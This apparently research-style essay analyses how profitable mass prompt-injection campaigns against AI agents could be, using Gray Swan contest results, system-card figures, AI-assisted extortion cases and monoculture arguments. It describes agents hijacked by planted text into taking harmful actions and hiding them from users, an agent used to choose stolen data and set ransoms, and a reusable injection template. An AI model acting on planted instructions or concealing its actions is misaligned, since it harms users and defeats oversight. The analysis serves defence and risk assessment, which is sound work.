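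In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its programming tool Claude Code to attack at least 17 organisations. They included healthcare providers, government bodies, emergency services and religious institutions, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*. Claude selected which data to take and analysed the victims' finances "to determine appropriate ransom amounts", according to Anthropic's report, as quoted in Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025).

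CyberInsider reported that the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency. Claude also drafted other ways to profit, such as selling the data or pressuring individuals inside the organisation. This is good evidence that a model can do the work that used to make tailored extortion slow. It is weaker evidence about income, since victims may not pay.

Since then, some gangs have said they are building their own tools. *ИИ-вымогатели* (Самусенко, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, reports research by the security company Positive Technologies on a gang called TITAN. The gang claims that its system sorts stolen documents by how confidential they are, finds those that would most embarrass the victim company, looks for signs of tax evasion, and works out the largest ransom the victim could certainly pay. It also says the system runs on the gang's own servers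 and processes up to 700 gigabytes in under an hour.

The speed is hard to believe if a language model reads everything. At roughly four characters per token, 700 gigabytes of plain text would be about 175 billion tokens, and the model would have to read nearly 50 million every second. Probably most of the data is not text, simpler software discards nearly all of it first, or the gang is exaggerating.

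Leaked chats from a second gang, The Gentlemen, are more convincing because its members weren't writing for the public. They discussed using their own models to find valuable files and put more pressure on victims, though a discussion doesn't prove they built anything.

Other reports suggest the same. In *Ransomware & IA*, an article for the French technology site LeMagIT, Marchive (2026) states that extortionists now use AI to put a value on stolen data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, fraud and cyber operations. A laboratory can only report the misuse it catches on its own service, so its cases leave out gangs that run private models, as TITAN says it does.

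The most dramatic number comes from CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, published in October. It is less useful because a link to AI could mean that a model set the ransom, or only that it corrected the grammar in a phishing email.

Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl are more sceptical in *Beyond the Hype*, a commentary published in August 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. They write that AI is "not (yet) fundamentally reinventing cybercrime". They argue that criminals usually innovate because someone has cut off their old source of income, and seldom because of new technology alone. This fits the reluctance to work that Allodi and colleagues found in their data on exploits. On this view, gangs that still make money by encrypting files have little reason to try hijacking assistants, however cheap it becomes. If companies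 stop paying for decryption keys, the gangs should become more interested in what the files contain.

These cases support the claim that models can find and price secrets, but the criminals all used their own AI, so the cases don't show whether a hijacked assistant would do the same for a stranger. The known targets were also organisations, which can pay far more than a private person.

The difference in what victims can pay matters a great deal for a mass campaign. Suppose that one hijacked mailbox in 150 contains a secret worth paying to hide, as in the Enron test. That rate comes from a single discovery in one company's mail, so it is little more than a placeholder. In the example with a million recipients and 100 takeovers, the attacker would find fewer than one such person on average, and would need about $30,000 from each to cover the costs. A company might pay that, but few individuals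 could. With 100 million recipients and 10,000 takeovers, there would be about 67 such people, and $450 from each would be enough. Even if searching is free, the attacker still has to cover the cost of reaching all the people with nothing to hide, which takes either rich victims or an enormous audience.

### Payments that nobody can reverse

Cryptocurrency weakens Herley's objection about banks. Nobody can recall a payment once the network has confirmed it, and the criminal can receive it without a mule. Carlini and colleagues mention Bitcoin as a recent technology that changed the economics of malware for this reason. The extortionists in the 2025 case demanded payment in cryptocurrency.

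An extortionist still needs a frightened victim who will buy cryptocurrency and send it, and some victims will refuse or go to the police. *Ransomware’s new AI tactic could inflate cyber claims* (Snape, 2026) reports a warning from legal experts that a new tactic involving AI could push victims into costly mistakes. If models can write the demands and keep pressing victims to pay, they could also save much of the labour that extortion takes, which would matter most when each victim pays only a few hundred dollars.

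An agent with permission to spend money might make the victim's consent unnecessary, though there is much less evidence for this than for extortion. Carlini and colleagues asked a model to send $500 through the website of a large international bank, assuming that an attacker already controlled the page. The model was able to get through the menus and forms in 11 clicks and 7 text entries, at a cost of about $3, which is little compared with the $500.

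The real bank asks customers for a second confirmation, separate from the login, whenever they pay someone new, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that this protects it from the attack they simulated. Google plans a similar safeguard for Spark, requiring users to approve high-stakes purchases. A thief could try to stay below whatever amount triggers the check, but would then get less from each victim. If the purchase is made by card, the victim's bank or card company may also refund it and pursue the seller.

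How much an attacker gains from hijacking an agent that can make payments depends mostly on rules that banks and vendors set, such as how much the agent may spend without asking and whether it may pay strangers. These rules could loosen, because an assistant that asks about every purchase is tiresome to use. Attackers could then earn more from each hijacked agent without improving their methods.

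## How often an injected message takes over an agent

Researchers seldom measure the takeover rate, p, directly. They usually publish an attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by some total. What they include in that total varies from test to test, and the same model can look nearly immune or highly vulnerable as a result.

### What a success rate counts

Suppose a tester builds ten scenarios, such as an assistant that sorts mail or an agent that fixes a bug, and makes 100 attempts in each to get the model to follow a hidden instruction. Ten of the 1,000 attempts succeed, two in each of five scenarios. The success rate is then 1 percent per attempt but 50 percent per scenario, if a scenario counts as a success when at least one attempt in it worked.

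Suppose all ten successes came from a single message, which the tester tried four times in each of those five scenarios. That message worked on 10 of its 20 tries, a success rate of 50 percent. The other 980 attempts used messages that never worked.

Laboratories also report the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. If every try had the same independent chance q, this would be

1 − (1 − q)^k

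If q, the chance of success on each try, were 1 percent, the attacker would have about a 10 percent chance of succeeding within 10 tries and a 50 percent chance within 69. In practice, the chance of success tends to rise more slowly with repeated tries, because attacks succeed easily in some scenarios and hardly ever in others.

An attacker who wants one company's files may be able to try 69 times, but an attacker who mails a million strangers usually gets one try at each. The mass mailer can test drafts in private and choose which one to send, so p depends on how well the chosen message works on agents the attacker has never seen. The failed drafts count towards the fixed cost, F.

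The amount each takeover must bring in depends heavily on the assumed takeover rate, p. In the earlier example with a million recipients, p was 1 percent and each takeover had to bring in $201. If p is 50 percent, about $4 is enough, and if p is 0.1 percent, the attacker needs $2,010.

### A baseline from 2025

Much of the evidence comes from contests in which members of the public can win prizes for breaking AI models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people tried to make agents break their operators' rules in 44 simulated settings, in fields such as finance, healthcare and customer support. They made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and more than 62,000 succeeded.

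The injected messages succeeded in 3.4 percent of attempts. The published average is 12.7 percent, apparently because Gray Swan divided the successes by user sessions, and one session could contain several attempts.

Participants could attack directly, by typing to the agent as its user, or indirectly, by planting text in something the agent would read. Direct attacks succeeded 5.7 percent of the time and indirect ones 27.1 percent. The gap was widest for violations useful to a thief. Indirect attacks got agents to take forbidden actions 36.8 percent of the time, against 4.2 percent for direct ones, and to leak confidential information 29.8 percent of the time, against 7.8 percent. One likely reason is that developers had spent years training models to refuse bad requests from users, and much less time training them to resist instructions buried in documents.

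Every model failed at least once in every scenario. Gray Swan then collected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. With one query per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20 to 60 percent of scenarios. After ten queries, most had broken them in close to 100 percent.

These last figures come from messages that had already worked at least once, so they better reflect what a careful criminal would send than the average over all attempts does. But participants wrote most of the messages for one particular scenario, and a mass mailer can't tailor a message to each recipient. The models tested are also well out of date.

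### A contest in which the user must not notice

A hijacked agent may expose the attacker by telling its user what it has done. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a later Gray Swan contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. The contest accounted for this risk by scoring most attacks as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and then hid it in its reply to the user.

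The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools for tasks such as shopping, banking or running a home. In 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer by looking at screenshots and moving the mouse. The attacker controlled one piece of text that the agent would read. In one scenario, a user asked for any urgent email, and the attacker wanted the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

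A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's reply from 0 to 10 on whether it concealed the attack, and an attack needed a score above 7 to pass. Seven scenarios used only the program, so concealment didn't affect their results.

Excluding exact duplicates, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. They chose 67,634 of these to submit for a verdict, and 8,648 succeeded. This is 3.2 percent of all attempts, or 12.8 percent of those submitted.

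Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model. Of some 12,000 attempts to attack it, 0.5 percent succeeded. The rates for the smaller Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, were 1.0 and 1.3 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least resistant, at 8.5 percent. The results look much worse when counted by scenario. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios the organisers scored, or 35 percent, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

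More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85 percent on a hard science exam, but attacks succeeded less often against Kimi K2, at 4.8 percent. Across all the models, the correlation between exam score and attack success rate was weak enough to be due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods matter more than capability.

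The success rate also varied somewhat with the type of work. Attacks succeeded 4.8 percent of the time against agents with tools, 3.1 percent against agents operating a computer, and 2.5 percent against coding agents. Of the three, the agents with tools are the most like an office assistant that reads mail.

The concealment rule lowers all these rates, in some cases by a lot. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts and met the concealment test in about 53 percent of those. Opus 4.5 met the test in only 24 percent of the attempts where it took the harmful action, which implies that it took the action in about 2 percent of all attempts, four times its official rate. A thief who already has the password may not care whether the assistant tells the user afterwards, but would care about the campaign as a whole, because users who notice something can warn the vendor.

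### Why these rates may be too high

Dziemian and colleagues describe their figures as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message, and warn against reading them as the frequency of real attacks. Participants saw the whole conversation before they wrote anything, knew exactly which action the agent had to take, including the details it had to fill in, and could watch which tools it used. Someone who mails strangers knows none of this and would have to research each target to find out, which is the labour the attack was meant to avoid.

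The harmful actions were also close to what the agent was already doing. Marking one email as read is a normal part of sorting mail. An attacker who sends one message to a million people has to make the same request of every agent, whatever it is working on, so the request will often look out of place. This mismatch probably lowers p, but the contest didn't test by how much.

Other features of the contest may have kept the rates down. The attacker got one message and couldn't adapt to the agent's answer, and the $40,000 prize pool may not have attracted the best attackers. On the other hand, the organisers switched off extended reasoning in most of the models, which may have raised the rates. In Kimi K2, the one model they tested both ways, reasoning made attacks somewhat less likely to work.

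The contest also gives a rough idea of what a working message costs. Participants averaged 200 attempts per success against Opus 4.5 and about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prize money comes to less than $5 per successful attack, which understates the cost because people also enter contests for fun and reputation, and Gray Swan supplied the models and instant feedback. Even so, the $20,000 fixed cost in the earlier example looks high if writing the message is the main expense.

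Participants also kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate throughout the contest and did not run out of ideas, even against the strongest models. If this is true of criminals too, an attacker can replace a message that a vendor blocks at about the same cost. A low cost would also make attackers less reluctant to switch attacks, a reluctance that Allodi and colleagues described. But the models in the contest stayed the same while people attacked them, whereas a real vendor could respond.

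### Using the same message again

A mass campaign needs a message that works more than once, so the most useful part of the Arena study is its rerun of old attacks. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine for any combination of model and scenario, and tried them on all 13 models and two others.

Many attacks that had succeeded against a model failed when rerun on the same model, because language models generate text partly at random. Still, on the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the reruns succeeded. This is the study's closest measure of how often a chosen message takes over an agent, and it is at least 100 times Opus 4.5's success rate of 0.5 percent over all attempts. However, it applies only to the same agent doing the same task, and an attack on a stranger's mailbox would be a different scenario.

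How often an attack worked on other models depended on which model it had already beaten. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 12 to 69 percent of the time on the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked on Sonnet 4.5 only 1 percent of the time, though they did work on other weak models. The 2025 contest had shown the same pattern, and also that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses.

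The variety of assistants may therefore do little to protect their users, since a message that gets past the best-defended model may get past most of the others. But the evidence is limited to 44 such attacks from 13 scenarios, and a few skilled people produced a large share of all the successes in the contest. Participants could also adapt what had worked on one model for use on another, which may make attacks seem more transferable than they are.

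Dziemian and colleagues then looked for attacks that worked in many scenarios with hardly any change of wording. They used software to group all the successful attacks whose texts were nearly the same. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all from one participant, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. No other group worked in more than eight scenarios.

The participant changed a few words in each near-copy to name the action that the scenario called for. The figure of 21 counts the scenarios in which at least one near-copy worked on at least one model, so it does not mean that any one version would work on half of all agents. But it does show that an attacker can reuse the part of the message that takes the most work to develop and change only a few words, which software could do at almost no cost.

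The tests have produced half a dozen rates for Opus 4.5 alone. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports three more from a separate Gray Swan benchmark that used only very strong attacks.

| What the test counted for Claude Opus 4.5 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All attempts in the Arena | 0.5% |
| Reruns of attacks that had beaten any model | 2.5% |
| One try with a very strong attack | 4.7% |
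| Ten tries with very strong attacks | 33.6% |
| Arena scenarios with at least one success | 35% |
| Reruns of attacks that had beaten this model | at least 50% |
| 100 tries with very strong attacks | 63% |

If each attempt in the separate benchmark had had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, an attacker would have succeeded within 100 attempts 99 percent of the time. The actual figure was 63 percent, so a large share of the test cases must have been much harder than average. Users' agents may vary in a similar way, with some following an injected message nearly every time and others never doing so, depending on their settings and the tasks they were given.

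### The newest figures

AI developers publish a system card, a report on testing and safety, when they release a major model. Anthropic's cards give the most detail on prompt injection. The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes results from later rounds of the Gray Swan contests. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that transferred well between models, all from the first half of the year, and ran them in 37 scenarios. The table shows how often at least one attack succeeded within a given number of tries.

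| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best rival | | | 9.2% |
| Most other rivals | | | 24% to 53% |

Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, but Gray Swan ran the tests. One difference in the test conditions may have favoured the rival models. The Claude models ran without Anthropic's special protections against prompt injection, while Gray Swan reached the other models through their public services, which may have had safeguards switched on.

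The success rate for a single try matters most to a mass mailer. The table doesn't give it for the rival models, but the formula for k tries allows a rough estimate. If every try had the same chance, success rates of 24 to 53 percent within 15 tries would correspond to about 2 to 5 percent for one. The true single-try rates are probably a little higher, because when the chances vary, the total climbs more slowly with repeated tries. A typical attack from this set might therefore take over a typical rival model a few percent of the time, and Fable 5.1 about once in a thousand tries.

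A criminal would send the most effective attack available, not a typical one. Attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in five of 7,124 runs, with about four runs for each of the 1,804 attacks. Five messages might each have worked once, or one message might have worked on all four of its runs. The average would be the same, but the second case would be much worse for users. With only five successes, at most one or two messages could have worked repeatedly. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test could not cover messages that nobody has written yet.

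Anthropic also tests its models in three settings with its own attacks or with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains to find weaknesses. The next table gives the attacks' success rates per attempt, without and with safeguards. All the models used extended reasoning.

| Setting | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older Shade | 9.26% → 2.05% | 2.68% → 0.39% | 0.3% → 0.09% |
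| Coding, newer Shade | 56.87% → 12.80% | 90.93% → 18.21% | 19.47% → 15.76% |
| Operating a computer, Shade | 0.07% → 0.07% | 0.18% → 0.18% | 2.25% → 1.46% |
| Browser, attacks from human experts | 2.64% → 0% | 2.09% → 0% | 0.28% → 0% |

In coding and computer use, the safeguards are probes that inspect whatever a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browser, they also include a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic calls this combination auto mode.

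Both coding rows cover Opus 5 on the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The success rate still rises from under 3 percent to over 90 percent in the newer test, because Gray Swan trained the attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. A low success rate may therefore only reflect a weak attacker. Anthropic considers the newer test much easier for the attacker than real life, because Shade is trained on the same scenarios used to test it. A criminal could also practise on a copy of a popular assistant, but not on the recipients' actual files and tasks.

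Even when few attempts succeed, many scenarios can be vulnerable. With safeguards on, the older Shade succeeded in only 0.39 percent of its attempts on Opus 5, but it succeeded at least once in 11 of the 40 scenarios.

Fable 5.1's high attack success rates in coding come from an older model, Opus 4.8, which answers requests that Anthropic's filter flags as looking like hacking. Attacks on coding agents often set off that filter. In the test with the newer Shade, Opus 4.8 answered about 64 percent of the requests, including every one where the attack succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests with no successful attacks. This result may overstate its resistance, because the filter could have removed the most dangerous attacks first. Users get whichever model answers, so the combined rate is the better measure of their risk.

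Anthropic made ten attempts in each of 110 environments, so each zero in the browser row represents 1,100 failed attempts. If the attempts were independent, that result would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.27 percent. At that rate, the example campaign would take over 27 of 10,000 exposed agents, and the attacker would need about $744 from each. Anthropic's experts also wrote these attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the newer ones.

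### How far rates have fallen

Success rates against the best models have clearly fallen, but it is hard to say by how much because the tests keep changing. For example, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, citing the model's release system card, reports an attack success rate of 2.0 percent within 15 tries on the Gray Swan benchmark and no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. In the September card, the rate for the same model was 4.8 percent within 15 tries, and attacks succeeded in 7 of 110 browser scenarios when the safeguards were off.

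Opus 5 probably had not become weaker. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the Gray Swan comparison and built the browser test from a different set of attacks. The Decoder's headline about solving the problem was reasonable at the time, but it applied to only one set of attacks.

Comparisons within one test are more reliable. On the version of the benchmark that The Decoder describes, the attack success rate within 15 tries fell from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5. On the September version, it fell from 6.5 percent for Fable 5 to 1.0 percent for Fable 5.1. In the Arena reruns, 45 percent of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The Arena comparison favors the newer model because nobody had written attacks for it. For this reason, Anthropic's comparisons now leave out models that a contest targeted.

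The largest improvement seems to have been in agents that operate a computer through its screen. For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reported that a single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and that 78.6 percent of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. The 78.6 percent figure matches 11 scenarios out of 14, and Anthropic's September test also had 14 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. In that test, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in one scenario and against Fable 5.1 in two. If the scenarios and the attacker were much the same, this is a large improvement in seven months, but Anthropic may have changed either.

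Progress in the browser was just as quick but less even. In May, according to VentureBeat, attackers hijacked Opus 4.8 in the browser 31.5 percent of the time without safeguards, more than four times the 7.03 percent rate in coding. By September, none of the four newer models Anthropic tested in the browser had a rate above about 6 percent without safeguards.

Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some kinds of malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) simply calls it more resistant than Opus 5.

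Other developers' figures are harder to interpret. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 percent of direct attacks and 97.13 percent of indirect ones in OpenAI's tests. Indirect attacks therefore succeeded 2.87 percent of the time, nearly 300 times as often as direct ones. The gap was about fivefold in the 2025 contest, which suggests that developers have made much faster progress against attacks from users than against attacks hidden in documents, although the two tests are too different for an exact comparison. The 97.13 percent score also means little unless we know how strong the attacks were. Opus 5, for example, would have scored about 97 percent against the older Shade and 9 percent against the newer one.

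PromptArmor, which sells protection against such attacks, describes its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. If PromptArmor is right, Gemini 4 Carbon resists the attacks in other tests very well but is not immune. Long tasks may be harder to protect because the agent reads much more along the way, and people increasingly delegate such work.

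The average user's agent may not run on any of these flagship models. Vendors have good reason to use cheaper models for simple, frequent jobs, and cheaper models have tended to be weaker. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that Haiku 5.5, released in October, largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On the Gray Swan benchmark, it was still less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly when it operated a computer through the screen. Anthropic cut its price by 90 percent for shorter requests and designed it for quick, repetitive work, a category that includes sorting email from strangers.

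## Why many agents can fail to the same message

An attack success rate is an average, so it does not show whether agents fail separately or all together. Failures are correlated when one agent's failure means another's is more likely, usually because both have the same cause. For AI agents, the most likely common cause is the language model, since millions of people use the same few models.

Suppose a message reaches 100,000 exposed agents and the takeover rate is 1 percent. If the failures are independent, about 1,000 agents are taken over, give or take about 30, and there is practically no chance of 2,000. Now suppose that all the agents share one weakness, and that the message has a 1 percent chance of hitting it. The average is still 1,000, but there is a 1 percent chance that all 100,000 agents are taken over and a 99 percent chance that none is.

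Real cases lie somewhere in between. If n is the number of exposed agents and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' failures (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide), the standard deviation of the number of takeovers is

√( n·p·(1 − p)·[1 + (n − 1)·ρ] )

In the example, this is about 31 when ρ is 0. It rises to about 995, almost as large as the average, when ρ is only 0.01, a correlation too small to notice by comparing two agents. A bigger group doesn't solve the problem, because only the independent part of the risk averages out. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) draws the same distinction between agents that each run their own model and a fleet that shares one, though its numbers are only illustrative.

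A criminal who can afford many failed campaigns might not care about the spread, since the average profit is the same. But correlation also affects what a criminal can learn by testing a message in advance. One success reveals little about the next agent when failures are independent, but if all agents share a weakness, it shows that the message works on all of them. Criminals could then send only messages that passed a test, and the takeover rate for those messages could be far above 1 percent.

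### The argument about Windows

Security experts had this debate two decades ago about Microsoft Windows. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, cited estimates that Windows had 94 to 97 percent of the personal computer market. They called this a monoculture, the farming term for growing a single crop. Attackers didn't have to guess much about the next computer, because nearly all computers had the same flaws. A spare machine protects its owner against a random breakdown, but not against an attack that also works on the spare. Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry.

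Geer lost his job at @Stake, a security company that did business with Microsoft. Both companies denied that Microsoft had any part in it, according to *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* (Fisher, 2004).

The technology blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) described a "monoculture penalty" for users of popular products. Criminals prefer to attack common products, and infections spread faster when most machines are vulnerable. The preference applies even to a message that doesn't spread by itself, because the attacker can divide the same fixed cost among more victims.

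Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, was more doubtful in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He pointed out that the Storm worm reached only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1 percent. Computers with the same operating system still had different firewalls, antivirus programs, patches and settings. He also thought the report had played down the drawbacks of diversity. One operating system locked down by experts may well be safer than two maintained by less skilled staff.

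Microsoft's side made similar points. In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Aucsmith replied that an airline does not guard against design defects by flying as many types of aircraft as possible. In the debate that Fisher covered, Scott Charney, then Microsoft's chief security strategist, argued that real protection would take millions of operating systems, not two. Bradner (2004) calculated that ten vendors who shared no code would limit an attack to about a tenth of an organisation's machines, but doubted that anyone could find more than three.

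For AI assistants, the objection about cost depends on whose risk we mean. Suppose a company gives half its staff one assistant and half another, and each assistant has a separate 1 percent chance of being vulnerable to a given message. Compared with using a single assistant, the chance that at least some employees' agents are vulnerable rises from 1 percent to about 2 percent, while the chance that everyone's are drops from 1 percent to 0.01 percent. A company that a single leak could ruin should therefore prefer one well-guarded assistant, while a government worried about millions of simultaneous victims should prefer several.

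### Why insurers worry about shared flaws

An insurer can promise to pay large claims because they seldom all arrive together. If 100,000 customers each have a 1 percent chance of losing $1,000 in a year, the average loss is $10 per customer. When the losses are independent, the insurer's total bill will almost never exceed $1.1 million, but when they all have the same cause, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $100 million in one year out of a hundred. If keeping money in reserve costs 5 percent a year, holding enough for the bad year adds about $50 to each premium, compared with about five cents when the losses are independent.

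In *Cyber-Insurance Revisited*, Bohme (2005) used this reasoning to explain why insurance against computer attacks was hard to provide. When a few platforms dominate, many customers can claim at once, so insurers have to charge more or refuse cover. He considered lower premiums for users of less common systems, which might also help those systems compete.

Some shared failures trouble an insurer more than others. Bohme and Kataria observe in *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (2006) that different kinds of cyber risk are correlated in different ways. A hostile document on one company's shared drive might hijack all of that company's agents and nobody else's. The company's loss would be severe, but an insurer with thousands of other customers can cover it. A weakness in a popular model could affect most of those customers in the same week.

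Insurers now make this argument about AI itself. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could bear a single $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports that Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, warned of simultaneous losses from flaws in widely used models and said such losses are hard to model with existing methods.

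Insurance premiums could in principle provide an independent estimate of how correlated the risk is, but few American insurers seem to have priced it. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reports that most neither explicitly cover AI losses nor exclude them.

### A market with three large providers

The market for AI assistants is less concentrated than the market for operating systems was in 2003. According to Sensor Tower data in Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026), ChatGPT had 46.4 percent of the market in early summer, Gemini 27.7 percent and Claude 10.3 percent. Every other assistant had less than 5 percent. ChatGPT's share was just under the 50 percent limit that Geer and colleagues proposed.

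With these shares, two users picked at random have about a 30 percent chance of using the same company's assistant. When Windows had a 94 percent share, the equivalent chance was at least 88 percent. The chance for assistants is higher if we count sessions instead of users. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had over 81 percent of the sessions on six chatbots in September. At that share, two sessions picked at random would have at least a 65 percent chance of both being on ChatGPT.

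The next table shows what each takeover in the campaign with a million recipients would have to bring in if the message worked on only one company's assistant. Exposure and the takeover rate are both still 1 percent. The table uses the Sensor Tower shares and assumes that agents with access to mail are spread among the companies in the same proportions, which may be wrong.

| Message works on | Share of users | Takeovers | Break-even gain |
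|---|---|---|---|
| Every assistant | 100% | 100 | $201 |
| ChatGPT only | 46.4% | 46 | $433 |
| Gemini only | 27.7% | 28 | $726 |
| Claude only | 10.3% | 10 | $1,951 |

Competition therefore gives some protection, but an attacker who targets the market leader needs only about twice as much from each victim. If ten equal companies shared the market, the attacker would need ten times as much. Bradner's doubt about finding enough vendors still applies.

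Assistants also have more in common than brand shares suggest, because one company's product may run on another company's model. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, uses models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Even models from different developers may fail together. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, caution against condemning shared algorithms based on a quick analogy with farming, but there is also evidence from how models behave. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak ones from the same company. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. It also describes an experiment in which 23 models each wrote programs to the same specification,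 and many of the programs failed in the same places.

Those are ordinary mistakes, and resistance to attack could follow a different pattern. The Gray Swan reruns are more direct evidence. Attacks that had beaten the best-defended model often worked on the others, while attacks that had beaten weak models seldom worked on strong ones. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on the same stronger model's outputs came to share more weaknesses. Some but not all attacks that work on one of the three large providers' models would probably work on the others.

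### What makes agents differ

Schneier's point about the Storm worm applies to assistants too. Two people with the same assistant may get different results from the same message, for several reasons.

Randomness in a model's output doesn't make the failures independent. Suppose a message has a 2 percent chance of hitting a shared weakness and, if it does, a 50 percent chance of taking over each agent. The average takeover rate is still 1 percent. In 98 cases out of 100 nothing happens, and in the other two the message takes over about 50,000 of the 100,000 agents, which is half as many as it would without the randomness but still a disaster.

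Differences in tools and permissions give more protection. An agent that cannot send anything out is safe from data theft, whatever the model does. In the profit formula, these differences mostly lower the exposure, x, before the takeover rate applies. They protect fewer people if most users accept the vendor's default permissions, because those defaults then become a shared weakness.

Context varies most between agents. One agent might read the message while summarising the morning's mail and another while looking for a flight confirmation, each with different text around it. Personal settings and stored memories also differ. This variation probably makes failures less correlated, but nobody seems to have measured by how much among real users.

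A single product may also use several models. The coding tests of Fable 5.1 showed that attacks can then get in through the older model behind it. This fits Schneier's warning that a mixed system is open to attacks on any of its parts.

Engineers have also tried to create diversity on purpose. In 2007, experts met to discuss a US Air Force plan to put almost identical software on all its new desktop computers. The workshop report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), distinguishes attacks on badly chosen settings from attacks on flaws in the software itself. Uniform computers resist the first kind better because experts can work out one safe configuration for all of them, but they are more vulnerable to the second because they all have the same flaws.

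The workshop proposed keeping the settings uniform and randomizing the software's internal layout. Windows Vista already did this by moving parts of the operating system in memory, so an attack written for one computer would often only crash another. Geer felt "total vindication" when Microsoft announced the feature, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

The advice about settings applies well to assistants, since a vendor can choose safer permissions than most users would. Randomizing the memory layout, which helped Windows because attacks depended on exact positions in memory, is harder to adapt. A hostile message works through its meaning, which stays the same if the vendor rearranges the software around the model.

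### Repairing every copy at once

A shared model can also help defenders, because the vendor of a hosted assistant can fix it for every user at once. The fix protects even people whose agents have received the hostile message but not yet opened it.

Published timelines from 2025 and 2026 show that vendors often take weeks or months to fix a reported flaw. Aim Labs, a security research group, reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May. The security company Radware reported one in ChatGPT's research agent that June, and OpenAI took about seven weeks to fix it. Salesforce took six weeks to fix a leak in its Agentforce product that Noma Security reported in July. Varonis, another security company, reported a flaw in the consumer version of Copilot at the end of August, and Microsoft fixed it in January 2026.

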